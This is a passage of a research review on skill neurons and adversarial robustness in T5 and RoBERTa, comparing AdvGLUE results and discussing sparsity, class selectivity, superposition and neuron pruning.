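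Suppression also affects the two models differently. A T5 neuron is often at zero anyway, so setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they often receive. RoBERTa's activations are not sparse, so zero may be an unusual value for many of its neurons, and some of the damage may come from that. This could partly explain why suppressing random neurons sometimes greatly reduced RoBERTa's accuracy. The drops in accuracy are therefore not directly comparable between the two models. Ackermann and Ohmer found that suppressing skill neurons affected RoBERTa more, and suggest that T5 may store the same information in several places.

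None of these tests shows that preserving skill neurons' activations would protect a model. A researcher could test this by running RoBERTa on an altered review, replacing its skill neurons' activations with their values from the original review, and checking whether the right answer returns. If it returned more often than when other active neurons' activations were replaced, this would support Ackermann and Ohmer's suggestion that attacks may work by changing skill neurons' activations. Coppola and Lee made the opposite replacement in image networks, putting values from adversarial images into runs on clean ones.

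### High overlap without robustness on AdvSST2

The published paper concludes that robustness "may be related to" a model's ability to activate the relevant skill neurons consistently. The Ackermann and Ohmer conference poster makes the stronger claim that robustness is higher when the skill neurons for clean and adversarial data overlap more.

The AdvSST2 results do not fit the stronger claim, because a large difference in overlap made no visible difference to robustness. T5's clean and adversarial rankings correlated at 0.57 or more, and RoBERTa's at 0.07 or less, yet the models' adversarial accuracies were 45.4% and 45.3%. T5's accuracy on clean text was 94.0%, so it lost almost 49 percentage points under attack. RoBERTa lost between 46 and 48 points if its true clean accuracy was between 91.8% and 93.5%.

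T5's neurons may still have predicted the label on AdvSST2 while something later in the model, perhaps in the decoder, produced the wrong answer. The overlap would then be real but would not prevent wrong answers. Alternatively, many of the neurons may have reversed, keeping their ranking but pushing the model toward the wrong label. The neurons' signed accuracies would distinguish these explanations, but the suppression tests can't because they left out AdvSST2.

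Overlap might still be necessary for robustness, even if this counterexample shows that it isn't sufficient. In the six comparisons, no model without overlap scored above chance. But all three cases without overlap come from RoBERTa, so anything else that makes RoBERTa weak on AdvGLUE would produce the same pattern.

Two models are also too few to establish a correlation between overlap and robustness. If the two properties were unrelated, the model with the higher overlap would still be the more robust one half the time. With three models, the rankings by overlap and robustness would match completely by chance one time in six, and with four models, one time in 24. Using three datasets doesn't solve this problem, because the same differences between RoBERTa and T5 are present in every comparison.

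The existing data would allow a better test within each model. T5's accuracy on AdvQQP had a standard deviation of eight percentage points over its five prompts, so some prompts made it considerably more robust than others. The main analysis averages each neuron's score over the prompts, which hides any connection between the scores and robustness. A researcher could instead calculate the overlap separately for each prompt and check whether prompts with more overlap also give higher adversarial accuracy. The model's weights would be the same for every prompt. Five prompts per dataset are few, but training more would take little compute.

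Researchers can also change overlap deliberately. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) did this for task-specific neurons by training a fixed share of a model's neurons and varying how many belonged to both the training and test tasks. Performance rose with overlap. In one experiment on classification tasks, training 10% of the neurons with 70% overlap gave a score of 82.0, slightly better than the 81.4 from training 30% with 10% overlap. The tests did not use adversarial data, and they changed which neurons were trained rather than which ones an attack left intact. Still, they show how an experiment could separate the effect of overlap from other differences between two models.

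Another limitation listed on the poster is that some skill neurons may reflect spurious correlations. For example, a neuron might predict the label in QNLI by responding to words that the question and the sentence share. An attack that made shared words misleading would then lower the neuron's predictivity, and restoring its usual activation would only restore the shortcut. Even if such a neuron stayed predictive under one kind of attack, it might not under another. Ackermann and Ohmer also caution that larger models might behave differently from the two small ones they studied.

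As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the comparison or extension to other models. The closest recent paper, *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks* (2026), describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. The method identifies neurons associated with a particular attack and retrains only those. It produced safe responses more than 90% of the time across several models, which suggests that changing selected neurons can make a model more robust to that kind of attack. But the method does not select neurons for how well they predict a label, and the experiments did not measure whether skill neurons keep their ranking.

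## Why the two models might differ

T5 and RoBERTa differ in their architecture, activation functions and pretraining. AdvGLUE is also not an equal test of the two models, because many of its examples were selected for fooling RoBERTa. Any of these differences might explain why T5's skill neurons stayed predictive on adversarial text while RoBERTa's did not. Some could also have raised both T5's robustness and its overlap without either causing the other.

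### Attacks aimed at RoBERTa

Ackermann and Ohmer suspect that T5 did better on AdvGLUE because the attacks targeted models based on BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues built the benchmark from five attacks that change words, five that rephrase sentences or add distracting text, and four sources of handwritten examples. The word-changing attacks look for edits that make a particular model give the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues used three surrogate models for this: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas.

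They kept an example only if it fooled all three surrogates. They then discarded examples in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words, and showed each of the rest to five people. They kept an example if at least four of the five gave it the original label. The table shows what happened to the successful attacks, in percentages averaged over the five word-changing methods.

| Outcome | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP |
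|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three surrogates | 61.5 | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| Too many changed words | 16.0 | 18.6 | 34.0 |
| Too little agreement among people | 8.1 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| People chose a different label | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Kept | 10.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

The surrogate filter removed more than half of the examples, while people rejected only 10–13%. Most of the rejected examples never reached an annotator, so Wang and colleagues' own figures don't support the claim in their abstract that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled annotators.

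The benchmark is therefore partly a collection of RoBERTa's mistakes, which can make other models look more robust than RoBERTa even if they are not. The same selection could also reduce RoBERTa's overlap. If its neurons tend to follow its output, they will also tend to predict the wrong label on texts that fool RoBERTa models. The RoBERTa in the neuron experiment was not one of the surrogates, but it belongs to the same family and probably shares many of their weaknesses.

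Tests that target no particular model give this explanation some support. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) compared BERT, T5 and GPT-2 on GLUE tasks after altering the texts in eight ways, including dropping the nouns and changing about 10% of the characters. On SST-2, BERT kept 92% of its original accuracy without the nouns and 84% with changed characters, while T5 kept 93% and 84%. On QNLI without the nouns, both kept 82%. On AdvGLUE, by contrast, the large version of T5 scored 23 points higher than the large version of BERT. However, these alterations are much milder than attacks, so they might not reveal a real difference in adversarial robustness, and the comparison did not include RoBERTa.

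AdvGLUE's results provide evidence against this explanation. The distraction attacks and handwritten examples did not have to pass the surrogate filter. They make up about 34% of the hidden examples for SST-2, 37% for QNLI and 15% for QQP. If targeting were the only reason for T5's lead, the lead should disappear on these examples. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the large version of each model, with all parameters trained, averaged over the tasks that include each kind of example.

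| Kind of example | Surrogate filter | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms with similar word vectors (TextFooler) | Yes | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Typos | Yes | 57.2 | 67.9 |
| Replacement words proposed by BERT | Yes | 60.5 | 64.6 |
| Synonyms from a knowledge base | Yes | 49.8 | 59.8 |
| Combinations of word changes | Yes | 55.9 | 58.5 |
| Changed sentence structure | Yes | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Added distractions | No | 41.9 | 42.2 |
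| Handwritten: negation and order of events | No | 37.8 | 69.0 |
| Handwritten: reasoning with numbers | No | 28.4 | 23.2 |
| Handwritten: sentence pairs written to fool models | No | 16.6 | 17.1 |
| Handwritten: misleading answers to questions | No | 35.1 | 52.6 |

T5's lead averages 5 points on the six filtered sets and 9 points on the five unfiltered ones. The unfiltered average depends heavily on one set, which includes sentences such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying". T5 has almost no lead on two of the other unfiltered sets and is behind on a third. Still, targeting can't account for all of T5's advantage, at least in these large models.

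Targeting also explains the AdvSST2 results poorly. The attacks there fooled T5 as often as RoBERTa, so a lower attack success rate cannot explain why T5's correlation stayed high.

Wang and colleagues reply to the general worry about surrogates by pointing to ELECTRA, another encoder-only model, which was not a surrogate but still has a lower average score than RoBERTa (41.7% versus 50.2%). This reply is weaker for the tasks in the neuron experiment, because ELECTRA's low average comes from MNLI and from RTE, which Ackermann and Ohmer dropped. ELECTRA matches RoBERTa on SST-2 and is four to five points ahead on QNLI and QQP.

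Researchers could test directly whether targeting a model lowers its overlap by running the same attacks against T5, keeping the examples that fool it, and scoring both models' neurons on them. If targeting does lower overlap, T5's correlation should fall and RoBERTa's should rise. If T5's correlation stays high, the cause must lie in T5 itself or in the way the method measures it. The attacks would need little adaptation. TextFooler requires only the model's confidence in each label, which for T5 is the probability of generating that label as text. The attacks would also yield more examples, since each example would have to fool only T5 instead of three models at once.

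### Sparse activations

T5's feed-forward layers use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You et al., 2022) measured what share of neurons have a nonzero output on a given token. In T5-base, the share was about half at the start of training. By the end, it averaged 2.7% over all layers, with 1.1% in the sparsest layer and 12.0% in the densest. This sparsity might make T5 more robust, or it might only raise the correlation between its rankings.

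Sparsity could protect a model because ReLU blocks small changes to negative inputs. If an attack raises a neuron's input from −1.0 to −0.4, the output stays at zero, so the change doesn't reach later layers. But RoBERTa uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that gives nearly the same protection. The same change moves GELU's output only from −0.16 to −0.14. RoBERTa may also have fewer strongly active neurons than the contrast with T5 suggests. When Li and colleagues trained BERT with ReLU, fewer than 10% of its neurons were active on a given token. With GELU, the neurons' inputs had a similar, mostly negative distribution.

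Sparse activity does not show that neurons have specialised. Li and colleagues trained an image transformer on photographs with random labels, and fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active afterwards. They suggest that sparsity comes from the training process, because early updates tend to push positive activations down, whatever the data.

The best evidence that sparsity improves robustness comes from an image transformer modified to be even sparser. For each input to a feed-forward layer, the modified version kept only the 128 largest activations and set the rest to zero. Both it and the ordinary version classified clean photographs with about 74.8% accuracy. With Gaussian noise added, the sparser version's accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary version, and it was two to three points more accurate on two other kinds of noise. These gains are small compared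 with T5's lead over RoBERTa of 22 points on AdvQQP and 15 on AdvQNLI, and random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. Sparsity also doesn't explain why T5 had no lead on AdvSST2, where its activations are presumably just as sparse.

The same technique would allow a test on text. Li and colleagues also trained versions of T5 with a limit on the number of active neurons. With a limit of 64 per layer, about 2% of the neurons in T5-base, the model performed nearly as well as the ordinary one. A researcher could train T5 with several different limits and compare the accuracy and overlap of each version on adversarial text. All versions would have the same design and training data, so sparsity would be the likely cause of any consistent difference.

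Even if sparsity did nothing for robustness, silent neurons could still inflate T5's correlation. Predictivity depends only on activations at the 100 prompt tokens, so a neuron is silent in this sense if it is inactive at all of them. It is unclear how many of T5's neurons are. In the first encoder layer, Li and colleagues found that every neuron was active on at least one of 409,600 tokens of ordinary text, and 99% were active on more than 1% of the tokens. But a neuron that responds to certain words in ordinary text might still be inactive at all 100 prompt tokens.

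Rarely active neurons can cause the same problem as completely silent ones. With balanced labels, a neuron that is active on a share m of the texts can have a predictivity of at most about 0.5 + m, because it makes the same prediction on all the others. If it is active on 3% of the texts, the limit is 0.53. To reach 0.90, it must be active on at least 40% of the texts, so T5's most predictive neurons cannot be typical of the model. Rarely active neurons will rank near the bottom on any dataset. T5's rankings therefore partly reflect how often each neuron is active, which may change little under attack even if the neuron no longer predicts the label.

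In RoBERTa, a GELU neuron with a strongly negative input is nearly inactive, but its output is not exactly zero. It is about −0.05 for an input of −2 and −0.004 for an input of −3. These tiny differences affect predictivity as much as large ones, so an attack could reorder hundreds of nearly inactive neurons in ways that don't affect the model's answer. In T5, the same neurons would all output zero and stay tied.

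An easy way to test whether the activation functions matter is to apply ReLU to RoBERTa's recorded activations before scoring them, without changing the model. If RoBERTa's correlation rises towards T5's, the activation functions explain much of the gap. Scoring both models again with shuffled labels would show how much of each correlation is unrelated to the label.

### The unscored decoder

RoBERTa's answer comes directly from its 12 layers, whereas T5 has 12 decoder layers between its encoder and its answer. Ackermann and Ohmer therefore compared all of RoBERTa with only the encoder half of T5. If an attack's effects build up from layer to layer, T5's encoder could look stable while its decoder goes wrong, which may have happened on AdvSST2.

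However, if depth were the whole explanation, RoBERTa's rankings should be stable in the lower layers too, and there is no sign that they are. RoBERTa's correlations are averages over all 12 layers, and none is above 0.07. If the lower six layers had a correlation of 0.3 and the upper six had none, the average would be 0.15. Noise could hide some agreement in the lower layers, which contain few predictive neurons.

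Neerudu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors from each of T5's decoder layers and measured how much worse it did on altered text. The first layers and some in the middle were among the most affected. The classifiers' accuracy also rose over the first few decoder layers and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the encoder has already done much of the processing. They did not run this test on the encoder, so the losses in the early decoder layers may have started in the encoder.

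A classifier trained on the encoder's output for ordinary SST-2 reviews would help locate the failure. If it gave the right label for AdvSST2 texts that T5 got wrong, the encoder's output would still contain the information needed, and the decoder would be failing to use it. If it made the same mistakes as T5, the failure would probably be in the encoder, despite the high correlation.

Finding the individual neurons in the decoder would require a way to score them without prompt tokens. The decoder starts from the same token for every input, so the researcher could measure activations there. A fair comparison would also require scoring RoBERTa's neurons at the blank, where it forms its answer.

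### Pretraining and model families

Wang and colleagues tested six models in 2021, and their results help separate the effect of T5's design from that of its original training. All six are large versions with all parameters trained for each task, and all except T5 are encoder-only. The table gives scores in percent, and its last row shows the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | AdvSST2 | AdvQNLI | AdvQQP |
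|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 58.6 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 52.5 | 57.1 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 63.0 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 56.4 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| Always the more common label | – | – | 58.5 | 59.3 | 70.4 |

Some encoder-only models have higher AdvGLUE averages than T5 and others have lower ones, so a model doesn't need a decoder to be as robust as T5. Pretraining seems to matter a good deal. BERT and RoBERTa have almost the same architecture, but RoBERTa trained for longer on more text, and its average is 16.5 points higher. The choice of surrogate models used to create the attacks probably doesn't explain this gap, since two of the three used RoBERTa and only one used BERT.

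It is harder to say which part of the training matters. RoBERTa was trained to fill in hidden words, T5 to generate hidden stretches of text, and ELECTRA to detect replaced words. ELECTRA did worse than RoBERTa on all five kinds of word-changing attack, even though its training seems well suited to attacks that swap words. These results include MNLI and RTE, where ELECTRA did badly in general, but they don't support the idea that its training objective protects it.

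T5 may also have benefited from earlier training on labelled tasks. Google trained its original T5 models on SST-2, QNLI, QQP and other labelled tasks, as well as on unlabelled text. The T5 in the neuron experiment is the same size as the original base model. If it was that model, it had already been trained on these three tasks before prompt tuning began, while RoBERTa had been trained only on unlabelled text. A later version, T5 v1.1, had no labelled tasks in its original training, so comparing the two versions could help test this explanation. However, v1.1 also has a different activation function, so the comparison would need to account for differences in sparsity.

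On the three tasks in the neuron experiment, the model families differ much less clearly than the averages suggest. Apart from BERT, the models mostly score within a few points of each other. Only T5 and ALBERT clearly beat the constant answer on AdvSST2, only ALBERT beats it on AdvQNLI, and no model beats it on AdvQQP. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to rank these models by robustness. Averaging a model's accuracy on the two labels would be better, because every constant answer would then score 50%.

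Unbalanced labels also affect the comparison by Neerudu and colleagues, who concluded that GPT-2 was more robust than BERT and T5. On MRPC, the paraphrase task with news sentences, GPT-2 kept 97% of its accuracy when they changed characters, while T5 kept 65% and BERT kept 43%. But about two-thirds of the pairs have the same meaning, so GPT-2's accuracy on the original text, 72.1%, was already close to the score for always answering "same". BERT's accuracy fell from 83.1% to about 36%, which is roughly what it would get by always answering "different". The typos may have made the two sentences in each pair look less alike.

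Scoring the neurons of all six models in the table would give six points instead of two. The existing method can score every layer of the five encoder-only models, so a missing decoder couldn't produce a link between overlap and robustness among them. If overlap and robustness were unrelated, the six models' rankings on the two measures would match exactly only one time in 720. With only six models, though, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.83 to be significant at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test for a positive link.

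Comparing different versions of RoBERTa would be more controlled. Wang and colleagues tested three methods of making RoBERTa more robust, including FreeLB, which adds small adversarial changes to the word vectors during training. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 58.5% to 61.7% on AdvSST2 and from 52.5% to 62.3% on AdvQNLI, both higher than T5's, but lowered it from 57.1% to 42.2% on AdvQQP. If more robust models have more overlap, the FreeLB version should have more overlap than the ordinary one on SST-2 and QNLI, and less on QQP. A researcher would have to train new prompts for the FreeLB version, because FreeLB changes the model's weights. But the two versions share their architecture, activation function and original training, so none of these could explain a difference between them.

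## Whether selective neurons make a network more robust

Two claims about neurons and robustness are easy to confuse. The first is that a network is harder to fool if its neurons are more selective, meaning that each responds mainly to one class. The second is that it is harder to fool if its neurons keep their role under attack, so that a neuron that indicates a positive review on clean text still does so on altered text. Ackermann and Ohmer's suggestion about T5 is a version of the second claim. Neither claim implies the other. A neuron that responds only to positive reviews might respond only to negative ones after an attack, and a neuron with a slight preference for one class might keep it under every attack.

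Researchers have tested the first claim more directly, because they can train networks to be more or less selective and then attack them.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, did this with image networks. Their units are channels, and a unit's activation is its average over the whole picture. For each class of image, they calculated the unit's mean activation. If μ₁ is the highest of these class means and μ₂ is the mean over all the other classes, the unit's class selectivity index is

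SI = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

A unit with a mean activation of 0.6 on cats and 0.2 on everything else has an index of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The neuron described earlier, which separates reviews perfectly with activations near 1.02 and 1.00, has an index of only 0.01.

To control selectivity, they added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

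loss = classification error − α × (mean SI).

The index is averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α discourages it. With α = −2, for example, a mean index of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the loss. The term leaves out the output layer, whose units must be selective because each one represents a class.

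Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds, or five for ResNet-50. The networks in each comparison had the same architecture and training data and differed only in α, so comparing them is a much better test of cause and effect than comparing RoBERTa with T5.

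### Opposite effects on corruptions and attacks

The first test used natural corruptions, such as random noise or reduced contrast, which do not target any particular network. Networks trained for lower selectivity were generally more accurate on the corrupted images. ResNet-18's accuracy, averaged over 15 types of corruption and five levels of severity, rose from 13.5% without the extra term to 17% with α = −2. It improved on all 15 types, ResNet-50 on 14 of the 15, and ResNet-20 on 14 of 19. Training for higher selectivity either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Differences in clean accuracy don't seem to explain this, because the results were similar when Leavitt and Morcos divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. The exceptions were some highly selective networks, which scored higher on this ratio, probably because their clean accuracy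 was already so low that it had little room to fall.

The second test used attacks with full access to the network. These attacks calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Higher selectivity helped against these attacks, but only as the changes to the images grew, because the more selective networks started with lower accuracy on clean images. The advantage was also less consistent for the two most selective versions of ResNet-20, which had lost the most accuracy on clean images.

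In one sentence, Leavitt and Morcos say the opposite, that accuracy under attack falls as selectivity rises. This is almost certainly a slip, because it contradicts their abstract, the heading of the same section and the captions of the figures the sentence refers to. In the workshop version, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), they say that decreasing selectivity increases vulnerability to attacks.

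The PGD attack may have been weaker than its limit suggests. It could change each pixel by up to 16/255, or about 0.063, but each step was only 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, reaching the limit would take about 627 steps. Leavitt and Morcos used 40 steps when they analysed how attacks change activations, which can change a pixel by at most 0.004, or about one brightness level out of 255. FGSM can reach the limit in its single step, but it is a crude attack. The networks might therefore rank differently under a stronger attack.

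Some networks resist gradient attacks only because their gradients give the attacker no useful direction. This is called gradient masking, and a different kind of attack may still fool such a network. To check for it, Leavitt and Morcos made adversarial images using networks trained without the extra term and tested the other networks on them. The more selective networks were again less vulnerable, at least to large changes, so masking can't be the whole explanation. But a network can also resist examples made using another network because the two networks differ, as T5 may have done on AdvGLUE. An attack that uses only each network's own outputs would be a better check.

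The third test used ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs selected because they fool an image classifier. Accuracy on 2,957 of these photographs was about the same at every level of selectivity.

Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether making a network more robust changes its selectivity. Training on PGD images, which makes networks more robust to attacks, raised selectivity, and stronger attacks during training raised it further. Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of an image to make networks more robust, lowered selectivity about as much as setting α between −0.1 and −0.2. They conclude that selectivity and robustness each affect the other.

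Leavitt and Morcos have good evidence that selectivity affects robustness, because they changed selectivity directly. Their evidence that robustness affects selectivity is weaker. PGD training changes both at the same time, so it doesn't show that one caused the other. It also made some units stop responding altogether. These dead units have a selectivity index of zero, and selectivity rose steadily with the strength of training only after Leavitt and Morcos excluded them.

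### Why selectivity might help only against attacks

Leavitt and Morcos offer an explanation based on how easily an attacker can change the units' activations. They measured how much each unit's activation responds to a small change in each image, then divided the standard deviation of these responses across images by their mean. This ratio was higher in selective networks, whose units responded strongly to small changes in some images and weakly in others, which would make them unreliable targets. Units in less selective networks responded more consistently, so an attacker could use more of them on any given image. The outputs of less selective networks also changed more when the input changed slightly.

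To explain their results, Leavitt and Morcos also measured each layer's dimensionality, the number of independent directions that account for 95% of the variation in its activations. Less selective networks had higher dimensionality in their early layers, and both corruptions and attacks changed their activations in more directions. Attacks increased dimensionality much more than corruptions did. They suggest that spreading class information over many units gives an attacker a larger surface to attack.

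Spreading information across many units could still help against noise, because random changes partly cancel. Suppose 100 units each add 1 to the evidence for the right answer, and a disturbance moves each contribution up or down by 2. If the directions are random, the total typically changes by 2 × √100 = 20, so the evidence might fall from 100 to 80, and the network is still right. If an attacker pushes every contribution down, the total falls by 200 and the answer reverses. With only one unit, no changes can cancel, so even a random disturbance reverses the answer half the time. Neuron A in Tsipras and colleagues' task behaves in the same way.

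This explains why spreading information helps only against noise, but not why less selective networks did worse under attack. The differences in how units respond are a more plausible cause of that result.

In the same measurements, units in less selective networks were easier to disturb on average, yet these networks did better on corrupted images, so units that change less don't always make a network more robust. But a unit's activation can change a good deal without the unit losing its role, as long as the activation stays on the same side of its baseline.

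### Features that share neurons

Another reason to expect selectivity to matter is that most neurons may help represent several features, meaning properties of the input such as "in French". Researchers often describe features as directions in the space of a layer's activations. A layer of 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 features, some directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This arrangement, called superposition, works on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, which keeps the interference small.

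Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit this interference. If feature j has activation aⱼ and direction fⱼ, the value that the network reads for it is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other features and fᵢ · fⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the network ignores any reading below 0.2. An ordinary input that fully activates one of them gives a reading of 0.1, which has no effect. An attacker who activates all 50 by just 0.1 gives a reading of 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The network now treats feature j as present although it is absent, and no single feature has changed much.

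The same could happen to a skill neuron. A neuron that responds mainly to positive sentiment, but also slightly to 50 unrelated features, would predict the label well as long as few of those features are active. An attack could then push it above its baseline on a negative review by activating many of them, without adding anything positive. The words that most activate RoBERTa's top SST-2 neuron include odd ones such as "starters" and "village", which would fit this account but could have other explanations.

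Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Making features active less often leads the network to store more of them. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored per hidden unit. It dipped where networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, but they argue this should have weakened the relationship rather than created it.

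Networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs became less vulnerable and stored fewer features per hidden unit. They were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict.

Researchers cannot directly count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. They expected the reconstruction error to be larger where there was more superposition. Among ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, those trained against stronger attacks had lower error, which fits their account.

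They could not think of a cause for the lower error other than reduced superposition. But Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier findings that adversarial training makes activations vary in fewer directions, which may make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial images activated more autoencoder features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, an average of 126 features were active on clean images and 351 on PGD images, but only 128 on FGSM images. The rise under PGD could come from interference, but an autoencoder might also activate more features on any unfamiliar input. Testing the autoencoder on images with random noise of the same size as the PGD perturbation would help to separate these possibilities.

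Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) partly got around this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by inserting a narrow layer just before a network's output. When this layer has fewer units than there are classes, the directions for different classes have to overlap.

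The first experiment used an artificial task in which the network must choose the class with the most evidence in its favour. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With fewer units, attacks succeeded, and accuracy under attack fell as the number of classes per unit rose. In theory, the most efficient attack changes each input in proportion to how well its direction in the narrow layer lines up with wₖ − wⱼ, where wⱼ and wₖ are the directions for the right class and the wrong one. The actual attacks closely matched this prediction, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0.

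The results for real images are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and examined how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the correct one and the target. For example, an attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car also lowers the score for "horse" and raises the score for "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, so overlap between the classes can't be the only cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

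Their work may also help explain why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. In the artificial task, 98% of attacks transferred between networks when the training data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way, but only 5% did when the data allowed different arrangements. RoBERTa models of different sizes learn from the same text. If this leads them to arrange their features similarly, examples that fool AdvGLUE's RoBERTa surrogates would tend to fool other versions of RoBERTa too.

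Two other papers give reason to doubt that less superposition makes networks robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that, in toy models, training against attacks makes networks drop features, and that these are the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues defined. With fewer features to store, the networks have less superposition. They may therefore resist attacks because they no longer use features that an attacker can easily reverse, and the reduced superposition may only be a side effect. This explanation still needs testing on real models.

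*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that as networks gain capacity, training against attacks shifts from reducing the number of features towards increasing it. This contradicts the prediction the paper tests, that such training always reduces superposition. A large network may be able to become robust by adding features instead of dropping them.

### Features with a single meaning

If networks are vulnerable because their neurons each have several meanings, giving each neuron only one should make them more robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Interpretability* with two methods. The first trains a network on unlabelled images and forbids negative values in its final features, which leads each feature to respond mostly to one class. The second passes the features of an ordinary trained network through a sparse autoencoder. The researchers then trained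 a simple classifier on each set of features.

The largest gains came when most of the training labels were wrong. The researchers randomly changed 90% of the training labels in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With ordinary features, the classifier labeled 34.4% of test images correctly, compared with 45.9% with the autoencoder's features and 48.1% with the non-negative ones. With correct training labels, all three scored between 66% and 67%. Single-meaning features also did better when the researchers added noise to the test images, and their advantage grew with the amount of noise.

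This last result seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos, who found that less selective networks were more robust to noise. Zhang and colleagues measure how close a feature is to having a single meaning by taking the images that activate it and calculating the share that belong to the most common class. If 80 of the 100 images that activate a feature show boathouses, its score is 0.8. A feature with a high score is also class-selective, so the two studies examined similar properties.

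The methods may affect clean accuracy differently because they act on different layers. Leavitt and Morcos encouraged selectivity in every layer before the output, and high selectivity reduced clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues constrained or replaced only the final features and lost almost no clean accuracy. Selectivity may reduce accuracy in early layers, which need to detect edges and textures that many classes share, but not in the final feature layer. Applying Leavitt and Morcos's loss term to one layer at a time would test this.

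Zhang and colleagues also adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to SST-2 by training a small add-on to its weights. In one version, they constrained the add-on's activations to be sparse, expecting this to encourage features with a single meaning. This version classified 94.8% of the sentences correctly, compared with 92.8% for the usual add-on, and preserved more of the model's safety training. This suggests that sparse changes interfere less with what a model has already learned.

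These experiments cover noise, wrong labels, unfamiliar images and small training sets, but not adversarial attacks. Leavitt and Morcos's results show that robustness to noise doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks.

### Changing particular neurons

Testing the second claim requires changing whether particular neurons keep their role and then measuring robustness. The most direct evidence comes from image networks, where Coppola and Lee showed that disturbing three first-layer channels can cause errors. Dong and colleagues' adversarial training made channels steadier and networks more robust, but it encouraged both at once, so the result doesn't show whether the steadier channels caused the robustness.

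A better experiment would separate these two effects by training two networks on the same attacked images. Training would require the most predictive neurons to stay steady in the first network and an equal number of randomly chosen neurons to stay steady in the second. If the first network became more robust than the second, the stability of its predictive neurons would be the likely reason.

A neuron's stability is useful only if the neuron helps the model. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, argue that some of the most influential neurons rely on shortcuts specific to a dataset, and that removing these neurons improves performance. For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, they estimate how much the score of the model's chosen answer changes as the neuron's weight rises from zero to its normal value.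 They rank the neurons by the average change over ten examples. They then try removing the top 5%, 10% and so on in one layer at a time, and keep the layer and percentage that give the highest accuracy.

The table shows percent accuracy before and after this pruning. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about short passages, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | SST-2 | BoolQ | MMLU |
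|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 88.6 → 93.5 | 70.5 → 78.1 | 44.9 → 49.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.9 → 92.1 | 75.2 → 82.4 | 63.5 → 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 88.0 → 92.4 | 86.1 → 87.7 | 60.7 → 62.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 87.6 → 90.4 | 82.0 → 84.4 | 70.2 → 74.6 |

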